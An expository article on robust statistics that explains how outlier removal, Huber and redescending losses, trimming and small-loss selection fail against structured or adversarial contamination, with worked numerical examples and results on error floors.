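# When outlier removal fails: adversarial and structured noise that resembles the true data

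## How learners suppress high-loss points, and the kinds of noise they meet

Outlier removal is a family of techniques for fitting a model to data that is partly wrong. Real data sets contain errors such as misplaced decimal points and mislabeled images, and a model fitted with equal weight on every record carries those errors into its predictions. The usual protection is to find the records the model fits worst, then drop them or give them less weight. Robust statistics, the field that studies such methods, grew largely out of a paper Peter Huber published in 1964, and people who train neural networks now use the same idea.

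Outlier removal works well against random, scattered errors. It can fail when the false records follow a pattern of their own, or when someone chose them with the method in mind. Such records may fit the model well, and the method then removes correct records instead. Whether this happens depends on the kind of noise and on how the learner (any procedure that fits a model to data) suppresses bad points.

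### Fitting by average loss

A model has adjustable numbers, its parameters, written θ. For each data point $s_i$ a loss $f_\theta(s_i)$ measures how badly the model with those parameters fits that point. Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the smallest average loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_\theta(s_i)$$

In regression, where the model predicts a number, the loss is usually the squared residual, which is the square of the difference between the observed and predicted values. The simplest regression has one parameter μ and predicts μ for every point. The μ that minimises the average of $(y_i-\mu)^2$ is the mean of the $y_i$.

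Squaring gives large residuals much more influence than small ones. Suppose we have eight readings of a quantity whose true value is 10: 9.0, 9.4, 9.7, 9.9, 10.1, 10.3, 10.6 and 11.0. Their mean is exactly 10. Adding a ninth reading of 30 raises the mean to 12.2, above all the true readings, and adding 3,000 instead raises it to 342. At μ = 10, the reading of 30 has a squared residual of 400, while the eight true readings together have 2.92, so moving μ towards the bad reading lowers the total even though it fits all the others worse. What matters in the end is clean error, the error of the trained model on fresh data of the kind it should have learned, and here a single bad reading greatly increases it.

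### Losses that flatten

One remedy is to change the loss so that a distant point cannot pull so hard. Huber's loss is quadratic up to a threshold γ and a straight line beyond it:

$$\ell_\gamma(x)=\begin{cases} x^2/2 & \text{if } |x|\le\gamma\\ \gamma|x|-\gamma^2/2 & \text{if } |x|>\gamma\end{cases}$$

A point's influence on the fit is the slope of its loss. *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (2020) gives the slope of the Huber loss as the residual itself inside the threshold γ and plus or minus γ outside it. With γ = 1, the nine readings give an estimate of 10.14 instead of 12.2, and changing the reading of 30 to 3,000 does not alter that estimate.

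The pull never goes away, though. The bad reading keeps tugging with force γ however absurd it is. Redescending losses go further: *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators* (2015) defines them by a slope of exactly zero beyond some cutoff. The standard example is Tukey's biweight,

$$\rho(x)=\frac{c^2}{6}\left\{1-\left(1-\frac{x^2}{c^2}\right)^3\right\}\ \text{ for } |x|\le c,\qquad \rho(x)=\frac{c^2}{6}\ \text{ beyond,}$$

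and with the common choice c = 4.685 the reading of 30 loses all influence, so that the estimate returns to 10.0. The Welsch loss, which Hammouda, Ndaoud and Seghouane (2024), in *Robust Regression under Adversarial Contamination*, analyse, only approaches flatness. It weights a point with residual r by $e^{-\tau r^2/2}$, which for τ = 1 leaves a residual of 3 with about one per cent of its weight.

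A redescending loss is harder to minimize than the Huber loss. The Huber loss is convex, so its total over the data is bowl-shaped and any route downhill reaches the lowest value. A redescending loss cannot be convex, and its total may have several valleys, some around the false points. Hammouda and colleagues show that larger outliers widen the region of bad valleys and push it further from the best one. The search therefore has to begin near the right answer, for instance at a Huber fit.

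The practical difference between the two kinds of loss depends on where the false points lie. Klooster and Nielsen (2025), in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, simulated samples in which 80 per cent of the points came from a normal distribution with centre 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 20 per cent all sat at one value, a fixed gap above the largest true point. The Huber estimate missed the centre by about 0.41 whether the sample had 25, 100 or 400 points. An estimator is consistent if its error goes to zero as the sample grows, so the Huber estimate is not consistent here. The Tukey estimate was nearly exact with a gap of 3 (off by 0.011 at 25 points and by less than 0.001 at 400). With a gap of 1, it was off by 0.394 at 25 points and still by 0.176 at 400.

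Those figures assume that the analyst knows the true spread of the data. The cutoff c is measured in units of that spread, which normally has to be estimated from the same contaminated sample. When Klooster and Nielsen estimated it with a standard robust measure, the false points inflated the estimate and so widened the cutoff until they fell inside it. For the gap of 1, the Tukey estimate was then off by about 0.5 at 400 points and by 0.386 even at 6,400. Statisticians use the term masking when false points prevent one another from being detected, and swamping when false points make correct ones look false.

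### Trimming

The second remedy leaves the loss alone and drops points outright. The learner fixes a share α of the data to keep and looks for the parameters and the subset that together give the lowest loss. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, write the trimmed-loss objective as

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \min_{S:\,|S|=\lfloor \alpha n\rfloor}\ \sum_{i\in S} f_\theta(s_i)$$

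where S is the set of points kept. With squared residuals this is least trimmed squares, which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1984. In the simulation with the gap of 1, where the Tukey loss struggled, least trimmed squares with the correct share was off by 0.061 at 25 points and by 0.001 at 400.

Solving the problem exactly is another matter. The number of ways to keep 900 points out of 1,000 has 140 digits, and even in linear regression no quick general method exists. So Shen and Sanghavi alternate between the two halves of the problem:

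1. Fit the model to all the data.
2. Compute the loss of every point under the current model, including points dropped earlier, and keep the share α with the lowest loss.
3. Refit the model to the points just kept.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds or when the kept set no longer changes.

If the refit is exact, neither step 2 nor step 3 can raise the trimmed loss, because step 2 picks the best subset for the current parameters and step 3 picks the best parameters for that subset. There are finitely many subsets, so the procedure converges. It may converge to a poor subset, since the first fit uses the false points and determines which points have high loss.

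Someone also has to choose α, and the choice is a trade-off between letting in false points and discarding true ones. Klooster and Nielsen report that, on a clean normal sample, least trimmed squares that keeps only half the data has about 7 per cent of the efficiency of the plain mean, so it is about as precise as a plain mean computed from one point in every fourteen.

A common yardstick for such methods is the breakdown point, the smallest share of false data that can drive an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. If X is a set of good points and Y a set of arbitrary points that make up a share ε of the combined sample, then the breakdown point of an estimator T is

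$$\epsilon^*(X,T)=\inf\Big\{\epsilon:\ \sup_{Y}\,|T(X\cup Y)-T(X)|=\infty\Big\}$$

The breakdown point of the mean is effectively zero, because a single bad point can move the mean arbitrarily far. It is one half for the Huber estimate of a centre and for least trimmed squares at its most cautious setting. No estimator can be expected to do better, because past one half the false points are the majority. Least trimmed squares keeps this breakdown point in regression, but Huber-type losses generally do not. A high breakdown point guarantees only that the error stays finite. The Huber estimate that missed by 0.41 at every sample size did so with 20 per cent contamination, far below its breakdown point.

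### Small-loss selection in neural networks

A neural network has too many parameters to fit exactly in each round, so its trainers use stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly picks a few examples at random and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower their loss. Small-loss selection trims inside this loop, so only examples with low current loss take part in the next update.

Shah, Wu and Sanghavi (2020), in *Choosing the Sample with Lowest Loss makes SGD Robust*, study a very simple version in which the algorithm draws k examples at random at each step and updates on the one with the lowest loss. With k = 1 this is ordinary training, and each example in a set of ten supplies 10 per cent of the updates. With k = 2, the best-fitting example supplies 19 per cent and the worst-fitting 1 per cent.

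A larger k suppresses bad examples more strongly if the model starts closer to the truth than to the errors, but favours them more strongly if the model starts among the errors. Shah and colleagues analyse a one-parameter case in which all the true points agree on one value, all the outliers agree on another, and the model starts at the outliers' value. The outliers then have zero loss, so the algorithm favours them. The model is sure to escape if the worst-case total chance of picking an outlier is below $1/(1+\kappa\sqrt{\kappa})$, where κ is the ratio between the steepest and the shallowest of the individual loss curves. If κ = 1, this bound is one half. When two examples in ten are outliers, the worst-case chance is 36 per cent for k = 2, 49 per cent for k = 3 and 59 per cent for k = 4, so the guarantee no longer holds at k = 4.

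In large networks, selecting examples by low loss also depends on timing. A big enough network can eventually fit almost any labels, and then low loss no longer distinguishes true labels from false ones. Selection is possible because the network tends to fit the false examples later. Shen and Sanghavi tracked accuracy on true and false training examples separately in four settings, including random and systematic label errors, and in all four the network was more accurate on the true ones early in training. They therefore stop the first rounds early, before the network memorises the mistakes.

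### Kinds of noise

How well any of this works depends on how the errors arise, and in particular on what the person or process behind them knows.

Random noise corrupts data by chance, independently of the model and of other errors. In Shen and Sanghavi's label experiments, a random error replaces an image's label with a wrong label chosen uniformly at random. These errors share no consistent pattern, so a model has little to learn from them.

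In regression, oblivious noise can be arbitrarily large and lopsided, but the corrupter must choose it without seeing the inputs. For example, someone corrupting a list of house prices could add a million to every fifth price but could not target large houses. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) distinguishes two versions, one that adds the false amount to the ordinary noise and one that replaces the observed value. Both are special cases of a model in which the false value may depend on the input.

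The errors in structured noise follow a learnable pattern, which can arise without anyone intending it. If every house in one district has its price recorded in the wrong currency, the false prices still rise with floor area, but along a different line from the true ones. In classification, the equivalent is systematic label error, where all the mislabelled examples of one class receive the same wrong label. Shen and Sanghavi expect this to be more harmful than random error because the errors all mislead the learner in the same direction, and they note that it arises naturally when people confuse some pairs of classes more than others.

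An adaptive adversary sees the data, and often the learning method, before choosing which points to corrupt and how. *Robust Regression under Adversarial Contamination* grants its adversary the inputs, the outputs, the noise on each point and the true parameters. A much weaker corrupter appears in Huber's 1964 model, where the data come from a mixture

$$P=(1-\epsilon)X+\epsilon N$$

of the true distribution X and an arbitrary distribution N. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) sorts adversaries by whether they see the true points and by whether they may add points, remove them, or both; Huber's sees nothing and only adds. The adaptive adversary's two advantages over it, according to *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024), are sight of the actual sample and the power to alter true points.

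The term "oblivious" is used differently in mean testing and in regression. In work on means, such as *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023), an oblivious adversary commits to the corruption before seeing the sample but may know the true distribution. For at least some purposes, the gap between this adversary and an adaptive one is smaller than it looks. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves a formal equivalence between editing a sample and editing, by the same proportion, the distribution that produces it. In regression, oblivious noise is independent of the inputs. The equivalence does not cover this case, because an adversary who edits the distribution can make false outputs depend on the inputs without seeing the sample.

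### The assumption that false points fit worse

Flattened losses, trimming and small-loss selection all assume that false points fit worse than true ones. Shah and colleagues observe that the outliers which skew a model most "are often those with high loss", and they leave stronger adversaries out of their analysis. Klooster and Nielsen make the assumption a formal condition. Their proof that the Tukey estimate is consistent requires even the mildest false point to move further and further out as the sample grows, and least trimmed squares is the maximum-likelihood estimate in a model where every false point lies further out than the true ones. The evidence for neural networks is experimental, and Shen and Sanghavi leave open why networks are slower to fit false examples and when they would not be.

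There is a further catch. Loss measures the distance from the fitted model, and the false points helped to fit it.

The eight readings can illustrate both outcomes. In the first case, we add two false readings, 30 and −12. The mean of all ten is 9.8, the two readings farthest from it are the false ones, and dropping them restores the mean to 10.0. In the second case, we instead add 10.9 twice and run the alternating algorithm, set to keep eight readings.

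| Round | Readings dropped | Mean of the rest | Distance from 10 | Total squared residual of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 10.18 | 0.18 | 4.216 |
| 1 | 9.0 and 11.0 | 10.225 | 0.225 | 2.135 |
| 2 | 9.0 and 9.4 | 10.425 | 0.425 | 1.735 |

Another round drops 9.0 and 9.4 again, so the procedure has settled. Both false readings are still in, two true ones are out, and the error is more than twice what it was before any trimming. (The Huber loss with γ = 1 does less damage: it gives 10.20, barely worse than the plain mean.)

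The failure comes from the trimmed-loss objective, not the search. The eight true readings have a total squared residual of 2.920 around their own mean, while the set that includes the two false readings has a total of 1.735, and no other choice of eight has a lower one. Starting the algorithm at exactly 10.0 does not help, because 9.0 and 11.0 are then the farthest readings and the same drift begins. More data of the same kind does not help either, since repeating each of the ten readings a hundred times and trimming the same share still gives 10.425.

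An adversary allowed to alter true readings could have produced the same mean, 10.425, by changing 9.0 and 9.4 in the original eight to 10.9 each. The adversary in the example could only add points, and the trimming rule made the deletions. A cleverer rule might do better on these ten numbers, but some kinds of contamination are provably undetectable by any rule.

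## Estimating an average when the false data imitate a shifted population

The simplest case of undetectable contamination arises in estimating a population's average from a sample. In Huber's model, the learner receives draws from the mixture $(1-\epsilon)P+\epsilon Q$, where P is the true distribution, the corrupter chooses Q, and ε is the contamination rate. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) notes that no estimator of the mean of P is consistent in this model, even if P is a normal distribution. More data from the same contaminated source cannot reduce the error below a floor proportional to ε.

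### How two populations can produce the same data

Suppose a clerk records the tosses of a coin, and one record in eleven is false. If the coin is fair and every false record reads heads, then 6/11 of the records are heads (5/11 from real tosses and 1/11 from false ones). If the coin instead lands heads 60 per cent of the time and every false record reads tails, then 6/11 of the records are again heads, all from real tosses. The two sets of records look alike however many tosses the clerk records, so nobody can tell from them whether the coin is fair.

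How different two populations can be before this stops working depends on their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event B:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,P')=\sup_B\,|P(B)-P'(B)|$$

The distance is 0.1 for the two coins, 0 for identical distributions, and 1 for distributions that share no values. If both distributions have density curves, the distance equals the area under one curve and above the other.

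Two clean distributions P and P′ can yield the same contaminated data exactly when their distance is at most ε/(1−ε). To see why a larger distance rules it out, suppose that $(1-\epsilon)P+\epsilon Q$ and $(1-\epsilon)P'+\epsilon Q'$ are the same distribution. Then for every event B

$$(1-\epsilon)\big(P(B)-P'(B)\big)=\epsilon\big(Q'(B)-Q(B)\big)$$

and the right-hand side cannot exceed ε, because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. To see why a distance exactly at the limit is small enough, let the corrupter of P draw false points from the density

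$$Q=\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}\,\max(P'-P,\,0)$$

The contaminated data then follow $(1-\epsilon)\max(P,P')$, the larger of the two densities at each point, scaled by $1-\epsilon$. A corrupter who starts from $P'$ and adds false points to imitate $P$ produces the same distribution. When $P$ and $P'$ are closer together, both corrupters have false points left over, but the two distributions still match if both put these points in the same places.

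The formula for Q also shows that the false points are ordinary values from the region where P′ exceeds P, with just enough of them to make up the difference.

*Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) turns this argument into a general lower bound. The bound depends on the largest gap between two parameter values whose distributions are within ε/(1−ε) of each other. Every estimator has a worst-case error at least on the order of that gap, whatever the sample size.

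### The error floor for a normal distribution

Two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and δ have total variation distance $2\Phi(\delta/2)-1$, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With ε = 0.1 the limit is 1/9, and setting the distance equal to 1/9 gives δ ≈ 0.28. The data then have the same distribution whether the true mean is 0 or 0.28. No number is less than 0.14 from both means, so in at least one of the two cases any estimator is off by at least 0.14 at least half the time.

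Suppose the true mean is 0 and 100 of the sample's 1,000 readings are false. The false readings all lie above 0.14, half of them lie below 1.32, and only about two lie beyond 3. Their mean squared distance from 0 is about 2.4, against 1 for the true readings, but this difference is of little use for identifying them because true readings share the same values. About 21 per cent of the readings at 1 are false, as are about 41 per cent of those at 2. False readings become the majority only above 2.6. Someone who knew the true mean and the corrupter's whole plan, and deleted every reading above 2.6, would remove about five of the 100 false readings and four of the 900 true ones.

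The contaminated distribution is symmetric about 0.14, so the mean, the median and a mean trimmed equally at both ends all converge to 0.14 as the sample grows. Trimming therefore does not improve the estimate. An analyst who knew that the true standard deviation was 1 might notice that the contaminated data have a standard deviation of 1.06 and conclude that something was wrong. But the mirror image of the corruption would produce the same value, so the analyst could not tell in which direction to correct the estimate.

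No other contamination at this rate can push the median further than 0.14 in a large sample. A corrupter does the most harm to the median by putting all the false points on one side of it. The median m then sits where $(1-\epsilon)\Phi(m)=1/2$. The same equation fixes δ/2, so the median's worst bias equals the floor at every contamination rate below one half. The median is the same whether the false readings are near 1 or near 1,000. Trimming does better against readings near 1,000, but no method has a smaller worst-case bias than the median.

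| Contamination rate | Largest distance that can be hidden | Gap between the two means | Error floor | Clean readings whose mean has a standard error equal to the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.013 | about 6,200 |
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.13 | 0.066 | 230 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 51 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 10 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 1.93 | 0.97 | 1 |

The last column shows roughly when extra data stop helping much. At 10 per cent contamination, the floor already matches the ordinary sampling error of 51 clean readings. For a contaminated fraction ε below one fifth, *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) puts the median's squared error at the order of 1/n + ε², in units of the variance. The first term shrinks as the sample size n grows, but the second does not. False points therefore do little harm only while their number is at most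 of the order of √n, or around a hundred in ten thousand.

As the contamination rate approaches one half, the floor on the error rises without limit, but slowly, and at 49 per cent it is still only 2.1 standard deviations. At one half, which is the highest possible breakdown point, any two distributions can produce the same data.

The floor is a worst case, and a particular corruption may do much less harm. In Klooster and Nielsen's simulation, the error of least trimmed squares was far below the 0.32 in the table, because all the false points were where trimming could remove them. To raise the error to the floor, a corrupter has to place false points among the true ones.

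### What the floor depends on

The floor is of order ε when the clean data are assumed to be normal. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) gives higher floors under weaker assumptions. If the clean data are only known to have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the floor is of order $\epsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\epsilon)}$, which a trimmed mean attains. If they are only known to have a finite variance, the floor is of order √ε.

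A small example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose 99 per cent of the readings are 0 and 1 per cent are 10. If the tens are false and every true reading is 0, the true mean is 0. If the tens are genuine, the true mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 1. Removing the tens as outliers causes an error of 0.1 if they are genuine, and keeping them causes the same error if they are false. The best compromise is off by 0.05 either way, about four times the floor for normal data with 1 per cent contamination.

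The floor also depends on whether the corrupter can only add points or can also remove true ones. In *Distribution Learnability and Robustness*, Ben-David, Bie and colleagues (2024) study learning a whole distribution from a known class, with error measured in total variation distance. They prove that if clean data suffice to learn every member of the class, then data with false additions suffice too, up to an error proportional to the false share. Their method runs the clean-data learner on every large subset of the sample, at least one of which contains no false points, and uses a selection test to pick the best of the resulting distributions. This amounts to trying every possible outlier removal, which is far too slow to use.

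No such guarantee holds for deletions. Ben-David and colleagues start with a class of distributions that cannot be learned from any finite sample. They then give each distribution an extra point that identifies it and appears with noticeable probability. The new class is easy to learn, but a corrupter who deletes the identifying point makes it unlearnable again. A cleaning rule that discarded this point as an anomaly would have the same effect.

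### Two rules and one disputed input

The same argument works for classification, where the learner wants a rule that labels each input correctly. Michael Kearns and Ming Li studied malicious noise, in which a corrupter may, with probability β, replace each training example with any input and any label. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, proves their limit using a construction with only two inputs.

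Suppose a college admits either every applicant who passes an exam or only those who pass and also have a reference. Every applicant in the data has passed, and eight in nine have a reference, so the two rules disagree only about the remaining ninth. Now let β be 10 per cent, so that 100 of 1,000 records are corrupted. Of the 900 genuine records, 800 are for applicants with a reference, all admitted, and 100 are for applicants without one. The corrupter fills the other 100 records with applicants who have no reference and marks each with the opposite of the real rule's decision. Under either rule, the data then contain 800 admissions with a reference, 100 admissions without one and 100 rejections without one.

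In general, the disputed input has probability β/(1−β). Genuine examples of it then appear at rate $(1-\beta)\cdot\beta/(1-\beta)=\beta$, as often as the false ones. The total variation distance between the two clean distributions of inputs and labels is also β/(1−β), so this is the same limit as in Huber's model.

Any fixed label for applicants without references misclassifies 11.1 per cent of all new applicants under one of the two rules. An estimator of a mean can choose the midpoint between 0 and 0.28, but there is no midpoint between two labels. Tossing a coin for each such applicant is the equivalent, and gives an expected error of 5.6 per cent under both rules. The theorem applies to any class containing two rules that agree on one input and disagree on another, so it covers almost every class anyone would want to learn.

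Trimming cannot break the tie, because each rule misfits exactly 100 records and fits the other 900 perfectly. If applicants without references were slightly rarer, making up 10 per cent of the genuine records, the false records about them would outnumber the true ones by 100 to 90. A learner that fits first and trims afterwards would then start from the false rule and discard all 90 true records.

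### Random label flips cost data but leave no floor

Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proposed a much milder model in 1988. Each label flips with probability η, below one half, independently of everything else. Diochnos works out how often a rule h then disagrees with the noisy labels. It does so if the label is honest and h is wrong, or if the label has flipped and h is right. Writing R(h) for the clean error of h, the total is

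$$(1-\eta)R(h)+\eta\,(1-R(h))=\eta+(1-2\eta)R(h)$$

The noise scales the differences between the rules' disagreement rates by 1−2η and adds the same η to every rate, so the order of the rules stays the same. The rule that disagrees least with a large enough noisy sample is therefore close to the best rule on clean data. In the admissions example, random flips at 10 per cent would leave nine in ten of the disputed records with the right label, so a majority vote would give the right answer.

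The smaller differences take more data to detect. For a finite class of rules that includes the true one, a sample of size

$$m\ge\frac{2}{e^2(1-2\eta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|H|}{\delta}$$

is enough to bring the clean error below e with probability at least 1−δ, where |H| is the number of rules in the class. The noise multiplies the requirement by 1.6 at η = 10 per cent, by 25 at 40 per cent and by 2,500 at 49 per cent. With 1,000 rules and both e and δ at 5 per cent, the formula asks for about 13,000 examples at η = 10 per cent and about 212,000 at 40 per cent. The learner does not even need to know η in advance, because the smallest disagreement rate in the class is itself an estimate of it.

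A result by Robert Sloan, which Diochnos also proves, suggests that malice does not explain the contrast with Kearns and Li. Here chance still picks the examples that the corrupter may touch, at rate η, but the corrupter decides whether to flip each label. The same sample size as before is enough. Compared with flipping every label that chance picks, each flip the corrupter declines to make removes one disagreement from the true rule's count and at most one from any other rule's, so the true rule keeps its lead.

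The error floor returns when the corrupter can choose which labels to flip. Diochnos gives an example in which the inputs fall into many small groups and the learner assigns one label to each group. The corrupter can make the learner wrong about a group by flipping just over half of its labels. Flipping slightly more than 5 per cent of all labels can therefore force an error of 10 per cent on clean data. If the corrupter flips exactly half the labels in each chosen group, the labels in those groups carry no information about the right answer, so no learner could recover it. The harm comes from control over where the errors fall. Random label errors do less damage in the long run, even when they are eight times as common.

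### Corrupters who cannot shape the noise

One way around the impossibility result is to assume that the corrupter has less control over the false values. *Learning Mixture Models via Efficient High-dimensional Sparse Fourier Transforms* (Kalavasis, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) studies one such model, called noise-oblivious contamination. The corrupter assigns a centre to every data point before any noise is drawn, and must give a share 1−ε of the points the true centre μ. Each point then receives random noise, which has the same known distribution for true and false points. This model differs from the oblivious noise studied in regression. Diakonikolas and colleagues call a nearly identical model mean-shift contamination, and *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (2025) treats the version with normal noise.

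The assumption suits some real problems, such as running thousands of statistical tests at once, where most results may scatter around one unknown centre and a minority around other centres. The assumption can't be relied on when someone enters false values directly into the data set, because that person can give them any distribution.

This corrupter cannot produce the shape of the false data that created the floor of 0.14. None of those false points lay below 0.14, but normal noise spreads the points around each false centre to both sides of that centre. The corrupter can come close to that shape, but some difference always remains, and a large enough sample reveals it.

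The estimators find the difference by means of the characteristic function, the average of $e^{2\pi i\omega x}$ over the data, which measures how the data line up with a wave of frequency ω. For data of the form "centre plus noise", this function is the product of one factor for the centres and one for the noise. Diakonikolas and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Estimate the characteristic function from the sample at a chosen frequency.
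2. Divide by the factor for the noise, whose distribution the learner knows. What remains is the factor for the centres.
3. Compare this with $e^{2\pi i\omega\hat\mu}$ for a candidate mean $\hat\mu$. Since nearly all the centres equal μ, the factor for the centres lies within 2ε of the value for the true mean.
4. Reject the candidate if the two differ by too much at some frequency, and go on through a fine grid of candidates.

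The learner needs a high frequency to distinguish two candidates that are close together, but at high frequencies the division in step 2 can greatly magnify the sampling error. At ω = 1, the factor for normal noise with standard deviation 1 is about 3 billionths, so the division multiplies the error by nearly 400 million. Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, has a factor of 0.048 at the same frequency, so the division multiplies the error by only about 20.

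The required sample size differs accordingly. Let t be the acceptable error. For Laplace noise, Diakonikolas and colleagues need a sample roughly proportional to ε²/t⁴, so halving t takes about sixteen times the data. For noise spread evenly over an interval, halving t only doubles the sample. For normal noise, the sample must grow exponentially in (ε/t)², so halving t multiplies the exponent by four. The estimator is consistent, but under normal noise its error falls very slowly as the sample grows.

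For some kinds of noise, even this structure is not enough. Diakonikolas and colleagues give the example of a density proportional to $(\sin \pi x/\pi x)^2$, whose characteristic function is zero beyond a certain frequency. The learner cannot divide by it at the frequencies that matter, so the error again has a floor of order ε.

### When most of the data are false

If most of the points are false, they can include several complete imitations of the true population. Suppose only a quarter of the readings are true, and the data form four equal clusters of the same shape around 0, 10, 20 and 30. Any of the four could be the true one. A robust estimator that returns a single answer may estimate the average of the wrong cluster, and trimming three quarters of the data would leave whichever cluster happened to be tightest.

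In 2017 Moses Charikar, Jacob Steinhardt and Gregory Valiant proposed a weaker goal, list-decodable learning, in which the method returns a short list of candidate answers and guarantees only that at least one is accurate. The list cannot be shorter than the number of convincing imitations, which is four here. The contaminated data cannot show which entry is right, so they suggested choosing it with a small sample that the learner knows to be genuine.

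Researchers can sometimes use other knowledge to choose among the candidates. Kalavasis and colleagues use list-decoding as one step in separating a mixture of populations. To find one population, they treat all the others as corruption and obtain a list of subsets of the data. They then discard the subsets whose averages lie near centres they have already found by other means.

The closer together the candidates are, the larger the trusted sample needs to be. With clusters 10 standard deviations apart, one trusted reading is almost always enough to identify the right one. With two candidates 2 standard deviations apart, three trusted readings give a 95 per cent chance of choosing correctly. The two means from the normal example are only 0.28 apart, so reaching the same probability takes 139 trusted readings. The plain mean of those 139 readings already has a standard error of 0.085, well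 below the floor of 0.14.

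## Linear regression: clustered outliers, and noise chosen after seeing the inputs

Linear regression predicts a response y as a weighted sum of inputs, usually plus a constant, and the learner estimates the weights, or slopes. Estimating an average is the special case with no inputs, only the constant. In regression, a false point can do harm through its input values as well as its response. Some of the resulting failures are specific to particular methods, and a better method fixes them. Others occur with any method because two different populations can produce the same contaminated data, which is also why there is a minimum error in estimating an average.

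### Ten false points and four true ones

In 1984 Hawkins, Bradu and Kass published an artificial data set that statisticians still use to test outlier detection. It has 75 points with three inputs each, all listed in SAS's *Robust Regression Examples*. The 65 true points have responses near 0 whatever their inputs are. Sixty-one of them have inputs between 0 and 3.4, and the other four, numbered 11 to 14, have inputs around (11.5, 27, 35). The ten false points, numbered 1 to 10, have inputs tightly clustered around (10, 20, 30) and responses near 10.

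Fitting all 75 points by least squares gives

$$\hat y=-0.39+0.24x_1-0.33x_2+0.38x_3$$

and the following residuals.

| Points | Status | Recorded response | Fitted response | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | false | 9.5 to 10.8 | 6.1 to 7.3 | 2.6 to 4.5 |
| 11 | true | −0.2 | 7.6 | −7.8 |
| 12 | true | −0.4 | 9.0 | −9.4 |
| 13 | true | 0.7 | 6.8 | −6.1 |
| 14 | true | 0.1 | 3.9 | −3.8 |
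| 15–75 | true | −1.0 to 0.9 | −1.1 to 1.1 | at most 1.8 either way |

The fitted plane has tilted most of the way towards the false cluster. The four far true points lie in nearly the same direction as the cluster, so the plane passes high above them too, and the three largest residuals belong to true points. Dropping the ten points with the largest residuals would delete all four far true points and keep four of the false ones. Masking and swamping both occur here, as they did on a small scale with the ten readings in the first example.

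Testing the points one at a time does not help much. In a leave-one-out test, the analyst refits the model without the suspect point and checks how far the point lies from the new fit. *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression* (She and Owen, 2010) explains that this fails when there are several outliers because the remaining ones still distort the fit or inflate the noise estimate, so the suspect point looks normal. In this data set, when the analyst leaves out one of the ten false points, the other nine keep the fitted plane where it was.

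Looking only at the inputs works no better if the analyst uses the usual Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point's inputs are from the mean of all the inputs, in units of the data's own spread. In the SAS listing, this distance is between 1.9 and 2.3 for the false points and 2.2 for point 16, an ordinary point, because the cluster has shifted the mean and stretched the spread. With a robust centre and spread, the false points' distances rise to about 30, against a cutoff of 3.1. But the four far true points have distances of 37 to 41, so a rule that removed points with unusual inputs would delete them too.

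Losing those four points makes the fit much less precise, because points with inputs far from the rest do the most to determine the slopes. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, call such points good leverage points if their responses follow the true relation and bad leverage points if they do not. With all 65 true points, the standard error of the fitted response at the centre of the false cluster is about 0.25. Without the four far ones, it is about 2.2, so the remaining data barely constrain the fit in that region.

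### Why the Huber loss fails here

A least squares fit makes the residuals, each multiplied by the point's inputs, sum to zero. The Huber loss caps the size of each residual in this sum at the threshold γ, but it does not cap the inputs. If the plane stayed at the true relation, each of the ten false points would add γ times its third input, which is about 30, to the sum for the third slope, for a total of 299γ. The third inputs of the 65 true points add up to only 243, so the true points could offset at most 243γ and the sum could not be zero. The same is true of any plane that passes more than γ below all ten false points, so the Huber fit must come close to at least some of them.

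She and Owen found the same problem with a method that gives each point its own shift, subtracted from its response, and penalises the total size of the shifts so that most are zero. They prove that this method gives the same slopes as Huber regression. On the Hawkins data it assigned shifts of −8.6, −9.7, −7.6 and −8.4 to the four far true points and none to the false ones, and it flagged those four as outliers at every penalty setting. Minimising absolute residuals has the same effect. In *The Derivative of Influence Function, Location Breakdown Point, Group Leverage* (2016), the same four points, numbered 11 to 14, have the largest residuals.

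She and Owen's first method shrinks every shift towards zero, so part of each large residual still affects the fit. They then changed that step to keep a shift in full if it exceeds a cutoff and set it to zero otherwise. The new version gave the ten false points shifts between 9.7 and 10.8 and every true point a shift of zero. It is the regression counterpart of a redescending loss. Setting the cutoff requires a good estimate of the noise level, which She and Owen took from a least trimmed squares fit.

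### Stars and telephone calls

The same pattern occurs in real data. Rousseeuw and Hubert plot the logarithm of light intensity against the logarithm of surface temperature for the 47 stars in the cluster CYG OB1. Most belong to the main sequence, where hotter stars are brighter, but four are giants, which are bright although their surfaces are cool. These four make the least-squares line slope downwards, and their residuals are no larger than those of some main-sequence stars. A least trimmed squares line follows the main sequence, and the giants lie far from it.

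The measurements of the giants are correct, and they count as false only if the aim is to describe the main sequence. Rousseeuw and Hubert recommend investigating flagged points before deleting any. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) reports a much larger dataset of 56,744 stars, in which a group of bad leverage points again turned out to be giants.

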